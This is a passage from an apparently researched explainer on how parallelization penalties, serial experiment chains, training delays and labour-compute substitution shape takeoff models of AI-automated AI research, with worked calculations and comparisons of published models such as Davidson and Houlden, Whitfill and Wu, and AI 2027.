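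Greater intelligence doesn't remove the need for sequential steps either. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated agent that explores a tree of technologies, where confirming one hypothesis makes others available to test. An intelligent agent stays ahead of a random one because it opens the important branches earlier. But no agent can finish in less time than the number of required confirmations multiplied by the time per test. With 30 confirmations and three days per test, the minimum is 90 days.

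That minimum applies when a laboratory runs one test at a time. If the 30 confirmations formed three independent chains of 10, the laboratory could work on all three at once and finish in 30 days. How close an agent gets to the minimum also depends on its skill, since a poor planner spends much of its time on tests that fail.

Some steps in a chain of research are thinking and others are experiments, and faster copies shorten only the thinking. If a chain has 90 days of thinking and 30 days of experiments, adding copies can't bring it below 120 days. Copies that think 50 times faster would cut it to about 32 days, a 3.8-fold speedup, and even infinitely fast copies would need 30 days.

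Most experiments in AI research are training runs. A training run is a long sequence of updates to a model's weights, each starting from the weights that the last one produced. Extra chips let a laboratory process more data in each update or run more experiments at once. But Trammell points out that a laboratory needs better technology, such as faster chips, to shorten the sequence.

He also argues that a company could not get enough chips to try every possible model at once and keep the best. Even if each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a model) were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion of them would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to use early results to decide what to try later.

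A long chain of dependent steps limits how fast one project can go, but a laboratory can run many projects at once. Gustafson's law, the usual reply to Amdahl's law in computing, similarly holds that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Liang thinks AI agents will mostly help in this way, by doing more routine work in the same time. The effect on a software intelligence explosion depends on whether the extra projects need each other's results. A thousand independent improvements can all go into the next model, but a discovery that depends on experience with that model has to wait until the model is built.

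### Trammell's limit on usable researchers

Chains explain why one project can only go so fast, but not whether that limit will rise as technology improves. Trammell models this directly, proposing that effective research input is whichever is scarcer, the raw amount of research or the parallelization technology that researchers need to divide, coordinate and combine their work. He gives agent teams as an example of such technology, because they let one project make good use of more computing power at once.

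He states the rule in words. In the terms of the equation for progress, it becomes:

g = c × A^(−β) × min(R, P)^λ

Here P is the largest research input that today's tools can use, and min(R, P) is the smaller of R and P. If R is below P, this is the ordinary equation, and λ still describes the parallelization penalty. Once R passes P, the growth rate is capped at c × A^(−β) × P^λ, and additional researchers contribute nothing until P rises.

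Growth after full automation depends on how P responds to progress. Suppose P rises in proportion to A^γ, so that a γ of 1 means each doubling of software also doubles the number of usable researchers. The number of copies rises in proportion to A, as before. When the limit binds, the growth rate is proportional to A^(γλ − β). Trammell's three cases then correspond to ranges of γ. The last column of the table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so r = 1.2.

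| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result | Range of γ when r is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input | The explosion happens as the ordinary model predicts | 1 or more |
| More slowly than research input, but fast enough to outpace rising difficulty | The explosion still happens, but takes longer | Between 0.83 and 1 |
| Only just fast enough to sustain steady growth | Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating | 0.83 |

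The condition for acceleration changes from r > 1 to γ × r > 1. When r is close to 1, a γ a little below 1 has a large effect. With a γ of 0.9, λγ − β is 0.04 instead of 0.1, so an economy that starts from the same growth rate takes 2.5 times as long to reach the point where the equation's solution becomes infinite. With a γ of 0.8, progress slows even though r is still 1.2.

Historical estimates of r are therefore not always enough to determine whether an explosion would happen. If software has grown more slowly than the research put into it, Trammell's model gives no explosion either. If it has grown faster, the outcome also depends on γ, which nobody has measured. Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. If he is right, we can learn from historical growth that P was above R, but almost nothing about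 how far above or how fast P was rising.

### A large jump and a finite ceiling

Trammell expects automation to raise the limit on how many researchers a project can use, perhaps in one large jump, because AI copies need no training and can share what they learn. He adds that the limit would still be finite.

How long the jump lasts depends on how fast the population grows. Suppose a laboratory can now use 10,000 human researchers at once, and automation raises this limit to 10 million AI copies. If the laboratory begins with 100,000 copies and doubles them every six months, it reaches the new limit after 40 months. If the jump were ten times larger, the laboratory would reach the limit only 20 months later. In the meantime, it could improve its tools, which is why γ matters more than the size of the jump in the long run.

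In his earlier interview, Trammell also argued that a fixed exponent might be too pessimistic. Human researchers coordinate badly because they exchange thoughts slowly. Writing and the internet each reduced that delay, but AI companies may be able to relieve the constraint faster by building larger minds instead of adding more of them. He concluded that the standard equation doesn't even work well as a bound, since it can be wrong in either direction.

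Trammell's 2026 article lists further gains that remain possible when adding more copies no longer helps. Each copy could become more intelligent, and developers could train copies to think less alike. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with one Bohr.

Trammell concludes that parallelization constraints won't necessarily delay or prevent a singularity, and that their size is an important empirical question that researchers have barely studied. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced the article under the heading that these constraints could "delay, or even prevent" a singularity, which is easy to read too strongly.

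One reader of the article accepted the general argument but expected better memory, continual learning and direct sharing of internal states between copies to remove most of the coordination problem. Experiment time would then matter more. The reader also noted that the model covers only technology, and that robots building more robots could still make the economy grow explosively without new inventions.

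The sharp cutoff is also a simplification. In practice, the benefit of each extra researcher probably shrinks gradually rather than dropping to zero at a particular number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits Trammell with a version in which a growing workforce takes on the most divisible tasks first, so each new task is harder to divide than the last. Lambda then falls as the number of researchers rises. If it were 0.7 for the first tenfold increase, 0.5 for the second and 0.3 for the third, 1,000 times as many researchers would make progress 32 times as fast, compared with 126 times at a constant 0.7.

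The direct test with NanoGPT could distinguish these versions, because it would show the point where additional agents mostly duplicate work or create coordination overhead. Trammell also wants to see how that point moves when developers invest in better coordination tools. One round of testing would estimate today's P, and later rounds with improved tools would show how fast P rises.

The paper behind the article suggests a cheaper method: studying the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT. Suppose contributors made 20 improvements one after another. Researchers could add each one separately to the original program. If all 20 still helped, different teams could have found them at the same time, and the longest chain would have a single step. If each helped only when combined with the earlier ones, the chain would have 20 steps, and a hundred teams could hardly have found them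 faster than one.

### Improvements that take time to deploy

A company can partly avoid waiting by overlapping its work. If a training run takes three months, the company can still start a new one every month and keep its researchers busy. But each new model uses only what the researchers knew when its training began, so a new idea takes three months to improve the AI workforce.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove what such a lag does to the equation. In their model, the difficulty of research depends on the current level of software, A(t), but the size of the workforce depends on the software that existed a time D earlier:

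dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (k × A(t − D))^λ

They show that this never becomes infinite in a finite time, whatever the value of r, as long as D is fixed and above zero. The argument has three steps:

1. Define B = A^β. The equation becomes dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^r, where C is a constant, because the terms in A(t) cancel.
2. During the first period of length D, the right-hand side depends only on software from before the start. It is finite, so B is still finite at the end of the period.
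3. The same reasoning applies to every later period, each of which starts from a finite level of software and uses a workforce that the previous period has already fixed.

If r exceeds 1, growth still accelerates. In the long run, the number of times software has doubled (the logarithm of A) is multiplied by r in each period of length D. With an r of 1.5 and a delay of three months, software that had doubled 40 times would reach a total of 60 doublings three months later and 90 three months after that.

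The table follows an example from the start, with a lambda of 0.6 and a beta of 0.4. The constant c is such that today's workforce, without improving, would double the level of software in three months. Both columns begin at the same growth rate and show the level of software as a multiple of its starting level.

| Months | Without delay | With a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
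| 6 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 26 | 8.1 |
| 12 | 163 | 19 |
| 15 | 3,000 | 47 |
| 18 | 8 million | 135 |
| 21 | Infinite since month 19 | 455 |
| 24 | Infinite | 1,900 |

The delay makes a modest difference in the first half year and a very large one after that. Even with the delay, software improves 1,900-fold in two years, so a delay that rules out a singularity doesn't rule out very fast progress. Growth in the number of doublings also takes a long time to settle at its long-run rate of 50 percent per quarter. Between months 21 and 24, the total rises from 8.8 to 10.9, an increase of only 23 percent. A forecast that started with one doubling in the first quarter and multiplied the total by 1.5 every quarter would be close for the first 18 months, but would predict 17 doublings by month 24, or a 140,000-fold improvement instead of a 1,900-fold one.

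The result depends on the delay staying the same. If AI systems halved the delay with every round of improvement, the waits would be 3 months, then 1.5, then 0.75, and infinitely many rounds would fit into six months. Li and colleagues also note that their proof doesn't cover systems with an additional, immediate form of feedback. Some software improvements may provide such feedback. For example, a more efficient program for running an existing model could increase the number of copies within days, without new training.

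They prove that a version with randomly timed discoveries doesn't explode either, but leave open whether it follows the same long-run rule. Their illustrations use values from another paper, a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01, and they don't present the resulting dates as forecasts. A lambda above 1 would mean no parallelization penalty, but the proof that nothing becomes infinite doesn't depend on lambda being above 1.

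### Working around slow steps

A laboratory can partly choose how long a chain of research steps is. If it had far more researchers than it could use, it would have good reason to redesign its work around the slow steps. It could run smaller experiments, guess a result and start the next step before the result arrives, or follow several branches at once.

Running smaller experiments could save the most time. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in sequence, each taking 30 days at full size, or 300 days in total. Experiments at a hundredth of the size might take about seven hours each. The laboratory could run all ten in three days and then spend 30 days checking the result at full size, finishing the project about nine times as fast.

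The time saved depends on how often small results hold at full size. If half of the projects pass the final check and the laboratory starts again after each failure, the average time is 66 days. If only one in ten passes, it is 330 days, longer than doing everything at full size. With these numbers, the small experiments save time only if more than about one project in nine passes.

In an article for Epoch AI, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past algorithmic advances and ran some small tests of its own. The team found that the largest advances couldn't simply be scaled up from smaller versions, and that researchers needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate them. This supports the commenters on Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment who doubted that small-scale results carry over to larger scales.

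However, the review describes advances that people made while computing power was growing quickly, and developers with plenty of chips have little reason to look for the smallest experiment that would have worked. The finding also concerns the largest advances, and a laboratory could still make many smaller ones with experiments that need little computing power. As Greenblatt points out, developers still use designs first tested on much smaller models. Even an experiment that needs a lot of computing power may not take long, because a laboratory may be able to spread it over more chips.

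Guessing ahead means starting the next experiment before the current one finishes, on the assumption that the current one will turn out as expected. Suppose a laboratory starts ten experiments at once, each planned as if all the earlier ones had turned out as expected. If it guesses each result correctly 80 percent of the time, an average of 4.5 steps will be useful in the time of one. Starting more than ten hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would give an average of only 5. At 90 percent accuracy the limit is 10. Because the limit depends on the accuracy of the guesses, researchers who predict results better could shorten a chain of experiments even when adding more researchers would not.

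A laboratory that can't predict an experiment's result can plan a follow-up for each possible outcome and run all the experiments at the same time. If each experiment has two possible outcomes, covering two steps takes 3 experiments, three steps take 7, and ten steps take 1,023. A thousand times as many experiments would therefore make the chain about 10 times as fast, and a million times as many would make it about 20 times as fast. Most of the computing power goes to branches that the laboratory turns out not to need, so this method suits experiments that need little computing power far better than large training runs on a fixed stock of chips.

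## Putting the penalty into a takeoff model

A takeoff model simulates how fast AI improves as AI systems take over AI research. Most of these models leave out Trammell's ceiling on usable researchers and represent the penalty with an exponent, lambda, or include it in r. They apply the exponent to different quantities, so a lambda of 0.6 can represent different assumptions in different models.

### Where each model puts the exponent

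Davidson's 2023 model uses an exponent of 0.7 and covers chip research and spending on chips as well as software. Forethought's 2025 analysis, which Davidson co-wrote, uses only r, and its graph of progress after full automation ignores the stepping-on-toes effect. Davidson and Houlden included the exponent again a few months later.

Three other papers treat the exponent, lambda, differently again. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) combines labour and computing power into one input and applies lambda to the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lets lambda change over time and never sets a value for it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies lambda to AI labour alone and leaves out computing power for simplicity.

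| Model | Where the penalty sits | Value | Reason for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | On research output, before it joins the running total | 0.7 | Davidson later said the penalty might be too small |
| Forethought (2025) | Only inside r | None; r of about 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with a fixed stock of chips | Growth rates give r directly |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | On labour and experimental compute together | 0.6, or 0.3 after weighting labour by one half (range 0.15 to 0.6) | Judgement; they know of no good evidence |
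| Whitfill and Wu (2025) | On labour and research compute together | At most 1, not estimated | They set out to measure substitution instead |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) | Inside the links between fields of research | Can differ by field | Progress in one field feeds research in others |
| Cunningham and colleagues (2026) | Inside the return to research | Not fixed | Two growth rates give the return |
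| Chan and colleagues (2026) | On AI labour alone | 1.40 | Average of central estimates for three fields of AI |

Chan and colleagues took the 1.40 from earlier estimates that count publishing authors. Like Erdil and colleagues' author-based estimates above 1, that figure is weak evidence that crowding helps. Chan and colleagues also warn that growing computing power may have inflated estimates of r.

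They can use such a high exponent because their calculation starts from today's pace of progress and leaves out the jump that would come from replacing a few thousand people with a much larger AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a researcher's day of work takes about 500,000, so the company could run the equivalent of roughly 20 million researchers. Even a 1,000-fold increase in researchers would make progress 16,000 times as fast at a lambda of 1.40, compared with 63 times at 0.6.

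Davidson and Houlden apply the exponent in two different ways. In their main equation, it applies to all research input, including thinking speed. When they estimate the first jump in progress, from replacing each human with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast, they use the separate rule and apply the exponent only to the number of copies. The copies then multiply progress by 2.8 and the speed multiplies it by 5.5, for a combined factor of 15. The pooled rule would treat 30 copies at 30 times the speed as 900 copies, for a factor of 7.7.

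In the network model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, research in one field also helps others. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software raises the output of software research by 0.8 percent and of chip research by 0.3 percent, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips raises the output of chip research by 0.8 percent and of software research by 0.3 percent. Neither field would accelerate alone, because 0.8 is less than 1, but together they would, because a 1 percent improvement in both raises each field's research output by 1.1 percent. A heavy penalty in one field can therefore matter less if other fields are helping it.

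### Combining labour and computing power first

Whitfill and Wu's equation, in the notation used so far, is:

g = θ × A^(−β) × F(K, L)^λ

Here K is the computing power for research, L is labour, θ is a constant, and F combines K and L into a single quantity of research effort. Doubling both K and L doubles F, so progress becomes 2^λ times as fast. λ therefore measures the penalty when computing power grows in proportion to the number of researchers.

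F also depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and a laboratory can keep raising its research effort on the same chips by adding researchers. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the chips limit research effort however many researchers are added. If σ is 1, F has the form that Davidson and Houlden use, with a constant weight for each input.

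The table shows how much faster progress becomes with 100 times as much labour and the same chips, if the two inputs start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | 12 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The choice of lambda changes the answer by a factor of eight when σ is 2.58, but when σ is 0.5, progress can't double at any lambda. A forecaster should therefore choose a value for σ before spending much effort on lambda.

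The elasticity also determines whether progress accelerates after full automation. Whitfill and Wu derive three conditions:

- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β.
- If σ is 1, it accelerates when λ multiplied by the weight of labour is greater than β.
- If σ is below 1, it accelerates only when β is negative, which means that improvements get easier to find as software advances.

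Lambda doesn't appear in the last condition. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because even a constant number of human researchers would then produce an intelligence explosion.

### Two opposite estimates of substitution

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and they measured how much the companies' computing power per employee rose in response. They found a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, when salaries rise 10 percent relative to the price of computing, a company uses 28 percent more computing power per employee.

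They then changed the input from computing power to the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than salaries. With this input, σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra large experiments.

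The paper doesn't establish which version is right. Its weakest data are on research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs only 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio could affect the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed over time. Such a change would most affect the second version, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments stayed constant.

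The second version also assumes that researchers don't get better at learning from small experiments. If they can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many on the same chips. A one-time gain doesn't change the conditions for acceleration, but AI researchers who kept getting better at learning from small experiments could keep running more useful experiments without more chips. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and ask for more data.

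### Models that need only r

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r, which they call the return to research, from the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort, so they don't have to choose a lambda. They calculate the growth of research effort as the average growth of researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighted by each input's share of spending.

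The figures they collect allow a rough version of this calculation. Leading laboratories' staff grew two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If staff grew 2.5-fold and computing power for research grew as fast as the stock of chips, research effort tripled each year. Estimates of software progress range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining (the main training phase) at small scale to 10-fold for everything combined, which puts the return between 0.4 and 2.1. There are no data on how much compute laboratories use to run AI researchers, so the true figure could be quite different.

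This return applies when people and chips grow together. On a fixed stock of chips, software gains raise only part of the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the return by how much software gains improve AI capabilities and by how much capability gains raise research effort. Progress accelerates without outside help if the product exceeds 1.

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their first calibration, progress accelerates if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. The gain per point seems to be increasing, so they don't rule out acceleration in the near future. In a research note on METR's website, two of them call the calibration "very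 loose and meant to be a first draft".

With this method, an error in lambda can't affect the estimate of whether progress accelerates. But like any estimate of r alone, the method doesn't show how fast progress would accelerate.

### Counting the shortage of chips twice

Suppose a laboratory doubles its researchers without buying more chips, and progress becomes 23 percent faster. That implies an exponent of 0.3 on the number of researchers, but some of the loss comes from researchers having fewer chips each. Davidson and Houlden's model already accounts for that part by giving labour a weight of one half, so a forecaster should divide 0.3 by 0.5 and enter 0.6 as lambda. Entering 0.3 would count the loss from scarcer chips twice. The exponent on labour would fall to 0.15, and 100 times as many researchers would make progress 2 times as fast instead of 4 times.

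Anyone borrowing an exponent therefore needs to know how computing power changed in the original evidence. In the direct test, for example, only the version that gives larger teams proportionally more chips measures lambda alone. The Stockfish estimate of 0.39 uses the number of tests as its measure of research. Tests take computing power to run, so the estimate is closer to an exponent on combined research effort than to one on labour alone.

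The same mistake can happen with r. Davidson and Houlden start from a value of 1.4, which comes from research on computer vision, and adjust it in five steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, also count | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
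| Researchers can't look for easy discoveries at new, larger scales | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software advances | 1.2 |

Two of these steps already account for a fixed stock of chips. A forecaster who multiplied the final 1.2 by labour's weight of one half would get 0.6 and predict that progress slows from the start.

### Changing lambda without refitting beta

Chan and colleagues pair a lambda of 1.40 with a beta of 1.01, which gives an r of 1.39. Someone who thinks 1.40 is far too high might lower lambda to 0.6 and leave beta alone. That would reduce r to 0.59, and each doubling of software would take a third longer than the last. But the new pair would not fit the history behind the original pair, because the same growth in research would have produced less than half as many doublings of software.

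If 0.6 is the right lambda for the past, beta has to fall to 0.43 to keep r at 1.39. Each doubling then takes 11 percent less time than the last, so progress still accelerates, but more gradually than in Chan and colleagues' version, where the reduction is 24 percent.

Beta should stay the same if the reason for changing lambda applies only to AI. Suppose human researchers had a lambda of 0.6, but copies of one model repeat each other's work more often and have a lambda of 0.4. How quickly research gets harder doesn't depend on who does it, so beta is still 0.43. r falls to 0.92, and progress slows. If copies instead share what they learn so well that their lambda is 0.8, r rises to 1.85. A forecaster therefore needs one lambda for the human researchers, to estimate beta from the historical record, and another for the AI researchers who will do the work.

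### Using one exponent for every kind of work

Extra researchers help much more with some parts of research than with others. Coding divides fairly well between people, but a laboratory can't usefully have a thousand researchers choosing its next big experiment. Suppose that a project spends half of its time on coding, with a lambda of 0.8. It spends 30 percent on designing and running experiments, with a lambda of 0.5, and 20 percent on choosing ideas, with a lambda of 0.2. If each part has to finish before the next begins, the gains are:

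| Researchers | Speed-up | Average λ since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| 100 times as many | 8.2 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 times as many | 16 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who measured an exponent of 0.52 over the first tenfold increase and held it constant would predict a 37-fold speed-up from 1,000 times as many researchers, more than twice the true figure. The exponent falls towards 0.2 as the workforce grows, because choosing ideas takes up a growing share of the remaining time.

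The predicted speedup from automation can depend heavily on which kind of work is automated. According to Davidson and Houlden, the 2025 forecast behind the scenario AI 2027 predicted that a superhuman coder would speed up software progress by a factor of 5, and a superhuman AI researcher, which also chooses ideas well, by a factor of 417. The AI Futures Model, which some of the same forecasters published in December 2025, also treats coding and research judgement as separate stages of automation.

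Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem for the results of research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and even if the process used no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Progress could accelerate for a while and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture. A laboratory that measures lambda on the first kind of work would probably overestimate it for the second.

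### How much the forecast moves

In the clearest sensitivity test of Davidson's 2023 model, lowering the exponent, lambda, from 0.7 to 0.1 added about five years to the forecast under his best-guess settings and about two years under aggressive ones. This is a modest effect for such an extreme change, since at a lambda of 0.1, 1,000 times as many researchers would only double the pace of progress. The effect is probably modest because the model also includes rising spending on chips, which improves AI without extra researchers.

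Davidson and Houlden list their exponent among the model's four main parameters but label it "less important". Its effect follows from their rule for simulating progress, which multiplies the time for each doubling of software by 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) to get the time for the next. Here p is lambda multiplied by labour's weight, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. The table shows how long software takes to improve a million-fold (20 doublings) if the limit is 44 doublings away and full automation at first makes progress 8 times as fast, as in their median case.

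| Starting r | p = 0.15 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.4 months | 7.3 months | 7.2 months |
| 2.5 | 4.6 months | 3.1 months | 1.8 months |

At their median r of 1.2, quadrupling p saves about a week. Progress speeds up a little until r falls below 1, then slows down, and a larger p strengthens both effects, so they nearly cancel. At an r of 2.5, quadrupling p makes the explosion 2.6 times as fast.

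The initial speed-up matters more in both cases. Davidson and Houlden give it a range of 2 to 32. At an r of 1.2 and a p of 0.3, the million-fold improvement would take 29 months at the low end and less than 2 months at the high end. Lambda helps determine this initial speed-up, so it is more important than its label suggests. Under their simple formula, the initial speed-up would be 9 at a lambda of 0.3 and 30 at a lambda of 1.

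A heavier penalty can make a slowdown milder if r stays the same. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month. With no penalty, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, and five doublings take about 300 days. With a lambda of 0.6, each takes only 20 percent longer, and five take about 220 days. The slowdown is milder because keeping r the same with a lower lambda requires a lower beta, which means research gets harder more slowly. The comparison assumes the first doubling takes a month in both cases, although a heavier penalty would probably have made it slower.

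Chan and colleagues' calculation is more sensitive to lambda, because r stays at 1.39 and software can improve without limit. They find that progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. The table shows the same calculation for other values of lambda, with beta adjusted to keep r the same.

| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months |
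| 1 | 0.72 | 23 months |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 37 months |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 54 months |

A forecaster who accepts their r but prefers a lambda of 0.6 would therefore expect the tenfold speed-up after about three years instead of a year and a half. These times leave out any jump at the moment of full automation, which would shorten them all.

When Davidson and Houlden included retraining time for each new AI system in their model, the chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one year stayed between 56 and 57 percent. Starting the simulation earlier, with AI gradually taking over research, raised the chance of fitting ten years into one from 17 to 32 percent. They think this is because the earlier start uses a higher r and a more distant limit.

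### What researchers were asked

Interviews with AI researchers can provide another check on lambda, but the surveys that Davidson and Houlden use included no direct question about the penalty. One survey asked five researchers how much faster AI would improve if a company replaced each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power, so they convert the mean into a 10-fold speed-up in software progress.

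The survey also asked the same five people to estimate the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments. These answers had a geometric mean of 14, which converts to a 28-fold speed-up in software progress. People often give a larger total when they estimate the parts separately, and nobody knows which answer is closer to the truth.

Under Davidson and Houlden's formula for the initial speed-up, if labour has a weight of 0.5, the 10-fold answer implies a lambda of 0.35 and the 28-fold answer implies 0.96. The same five people's answers therefore support both a heavy penalty and almost none. The values also depend on labour's weight. If it is 0.4 instead, the two answers imply 0.69 and 1.45.

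AI 2027 instead asked researchers how much slower they would work with a tenth of the computing power. They estimated that their progress would be 40 percent slower, and AI 2027 combined this with other assumptions to predict a 21-fold speed-up. The answer mainly reflects how much researchers depend on chips. It gives little evidence of how much they get in each other's way, because the question keeps the number of researchers fixed.

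A more useful survey would ask researchers how much faster their company would make progress with ten times as many people and ten times as many chips, and then with ten times as many people but the same number of chips. The first answer would give a lambda, and comparing the two would give labour's weight.

### Drawing lambda in a Monte Carlo run

Forecasters who are unsure about their parameters often use a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model thousands of times with values drawn at random from a range. The results can be misleading if related parameters are drawn independently. Suppose historical growth shows that r is 1, and lambda is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. Beta must then equal lambda in every run. If the simulation draws beta separately from the same two values, a quarter of the runs will have an r of 0.5 and another quarter an r of 2. The forecast will then include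 slowdowns and explosions that the historical evidence rules out.

Davidson and Houlden avoid this by drawing r and p separately and letting them determine beta. They considered the objection that lambda and beta are the more fundamental quantities, but their best evidence is about r. A high draw of p should therefore come with a high beta, so that r still fits the evidence. They draw p from 0.15 to 0.6 and r from 0.4 to 3.6, both on a logarithmic scale, which makes a halving as likely as a doubling. With a labour weight of 0.5, the top of the range for p implies a lambda of 1.2. Anyone who thinks lambda can't exceed 1 would need to lower the top of that range or assume a higher weight for labour.

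They draw the initial speed-up separately as well, and this is harder to justify. A run can combine a very heavy penalty with a 32-fold initial speed-up, even though a heavy penalty is one of the main reasons to expect a smaller one. A simulation that keeps the parameters consistent would make its draws in this order:

1. Draw r for past research, in which people and chips both grew, using evidence from growth rates.
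2. Draw lambda for human researchers and divide it by r to get beta.
3. Draw lambda for AI copies, starting from the human value and adjusting it for how copies differ from people.
4. Draw labour's weight, α, and multiply it by the lambda for copies and divide by beta. This gives r on a fixed stock of chips.
5. Calculate the initial speed-up from the same lambda and the same weight, instead of drawing it separately.

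For example, suppose one run draws a historical r of 1.8, a human lambda of 0.6, an AI lambda of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5. Beta is then 0.33, and r on fixed chips is 0.75. With 30 AI copies per human researcher, each working 30 times as fast, progress is 13 times as fast at first and then slows down. If another run draws lambdas half as large and the same other values, r on fixed chips is still 0.75, but progress is only 8 times as fast at first and then slows down more gradually.

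The range for r in the first step should be wide. The three fields of AI that Chan and colleagues average have central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 percent ranges run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2. These estimates count only authors as the research input, although computing power was also growing, so they are not quite the r that the first step needs. A forecaster can correct for this by adding the growth of computing power to the growth of research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues do. If computing power grew faster than the number of authors, the correction lowers r.

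## A worked estimate for 100 times more researchers at 20 times the speed

Working through a single case by hand makes it easier to see how much each assumption matters. Suppose a laboratory replaces its 3,000 researchers with 300,000 copies of an AI, or 100 copies per person. Each copy is as skilled as the person it replaces and works 20 times as fast. The aim is to estimate how many times faster the laboratory's software research would go immediately after the switch. The figures are illustrative, though some published estimates come close to them.

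### How many copies a laboratory could run

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* is the closest match to this scenario. It follows an imagined leading AI company that, in early 2027, uses 6 percent of its computing power to run 300,000 copies of its AI at about 20 times human thinking speed. By the end of the year, it runs 600,000 copies at almost twice that speed. The share stays at 6 percent because running more copies would leave too few chips for experiments.

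The company could have chosen a different mix of copies and speed. AI 2027 calculates that 1,000 of the specialised chips it expects in 2027 could run about 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Running copies 30 times faster therefore reduces their number by a factor of 440. If the penalty applies only to the number of copies, running fewer, faster copies is more productive when lambda is below 0.56.

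Other estimates count human-equivalent workers, which already include speed, so the comparable figure here is 6 million (300,000 copies at 20 times the speed). Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) divides the tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the tokens needed for a person's day of work. Its median is 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Chan and colleagues reach about 20 million by a similar method and allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

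These totals use all the chips OpenAI has for running models, including those that serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that these chips provide about 44 percent of the company's computing power. If OpenAI used only 6 percent of its computing power for research, as in AI 2027, the 7 million workers would become about 950,000, or 320 times the 3,000 researchers. By this estimate, a laboratory with OpenAI's 2025 chips could not have reached a product of 2,000 without taking many of them away from customers.

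For comparison, Anthropic's 30,000 agents in August 2026 would be ten for each researcher at a laboratory of 3,000, though they still needed human supervision. Increasing the number of agents tenfold, or even 100-fold, might not take long. According to Chan and colleagues, the cost of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. If costs kept falling at those rates and the laboratory spent all the savings on running more copies, a 100-fold increase would take between eight months and about two years. Better chips caused part of the fall, so the increase would take longer with software improvements alone.

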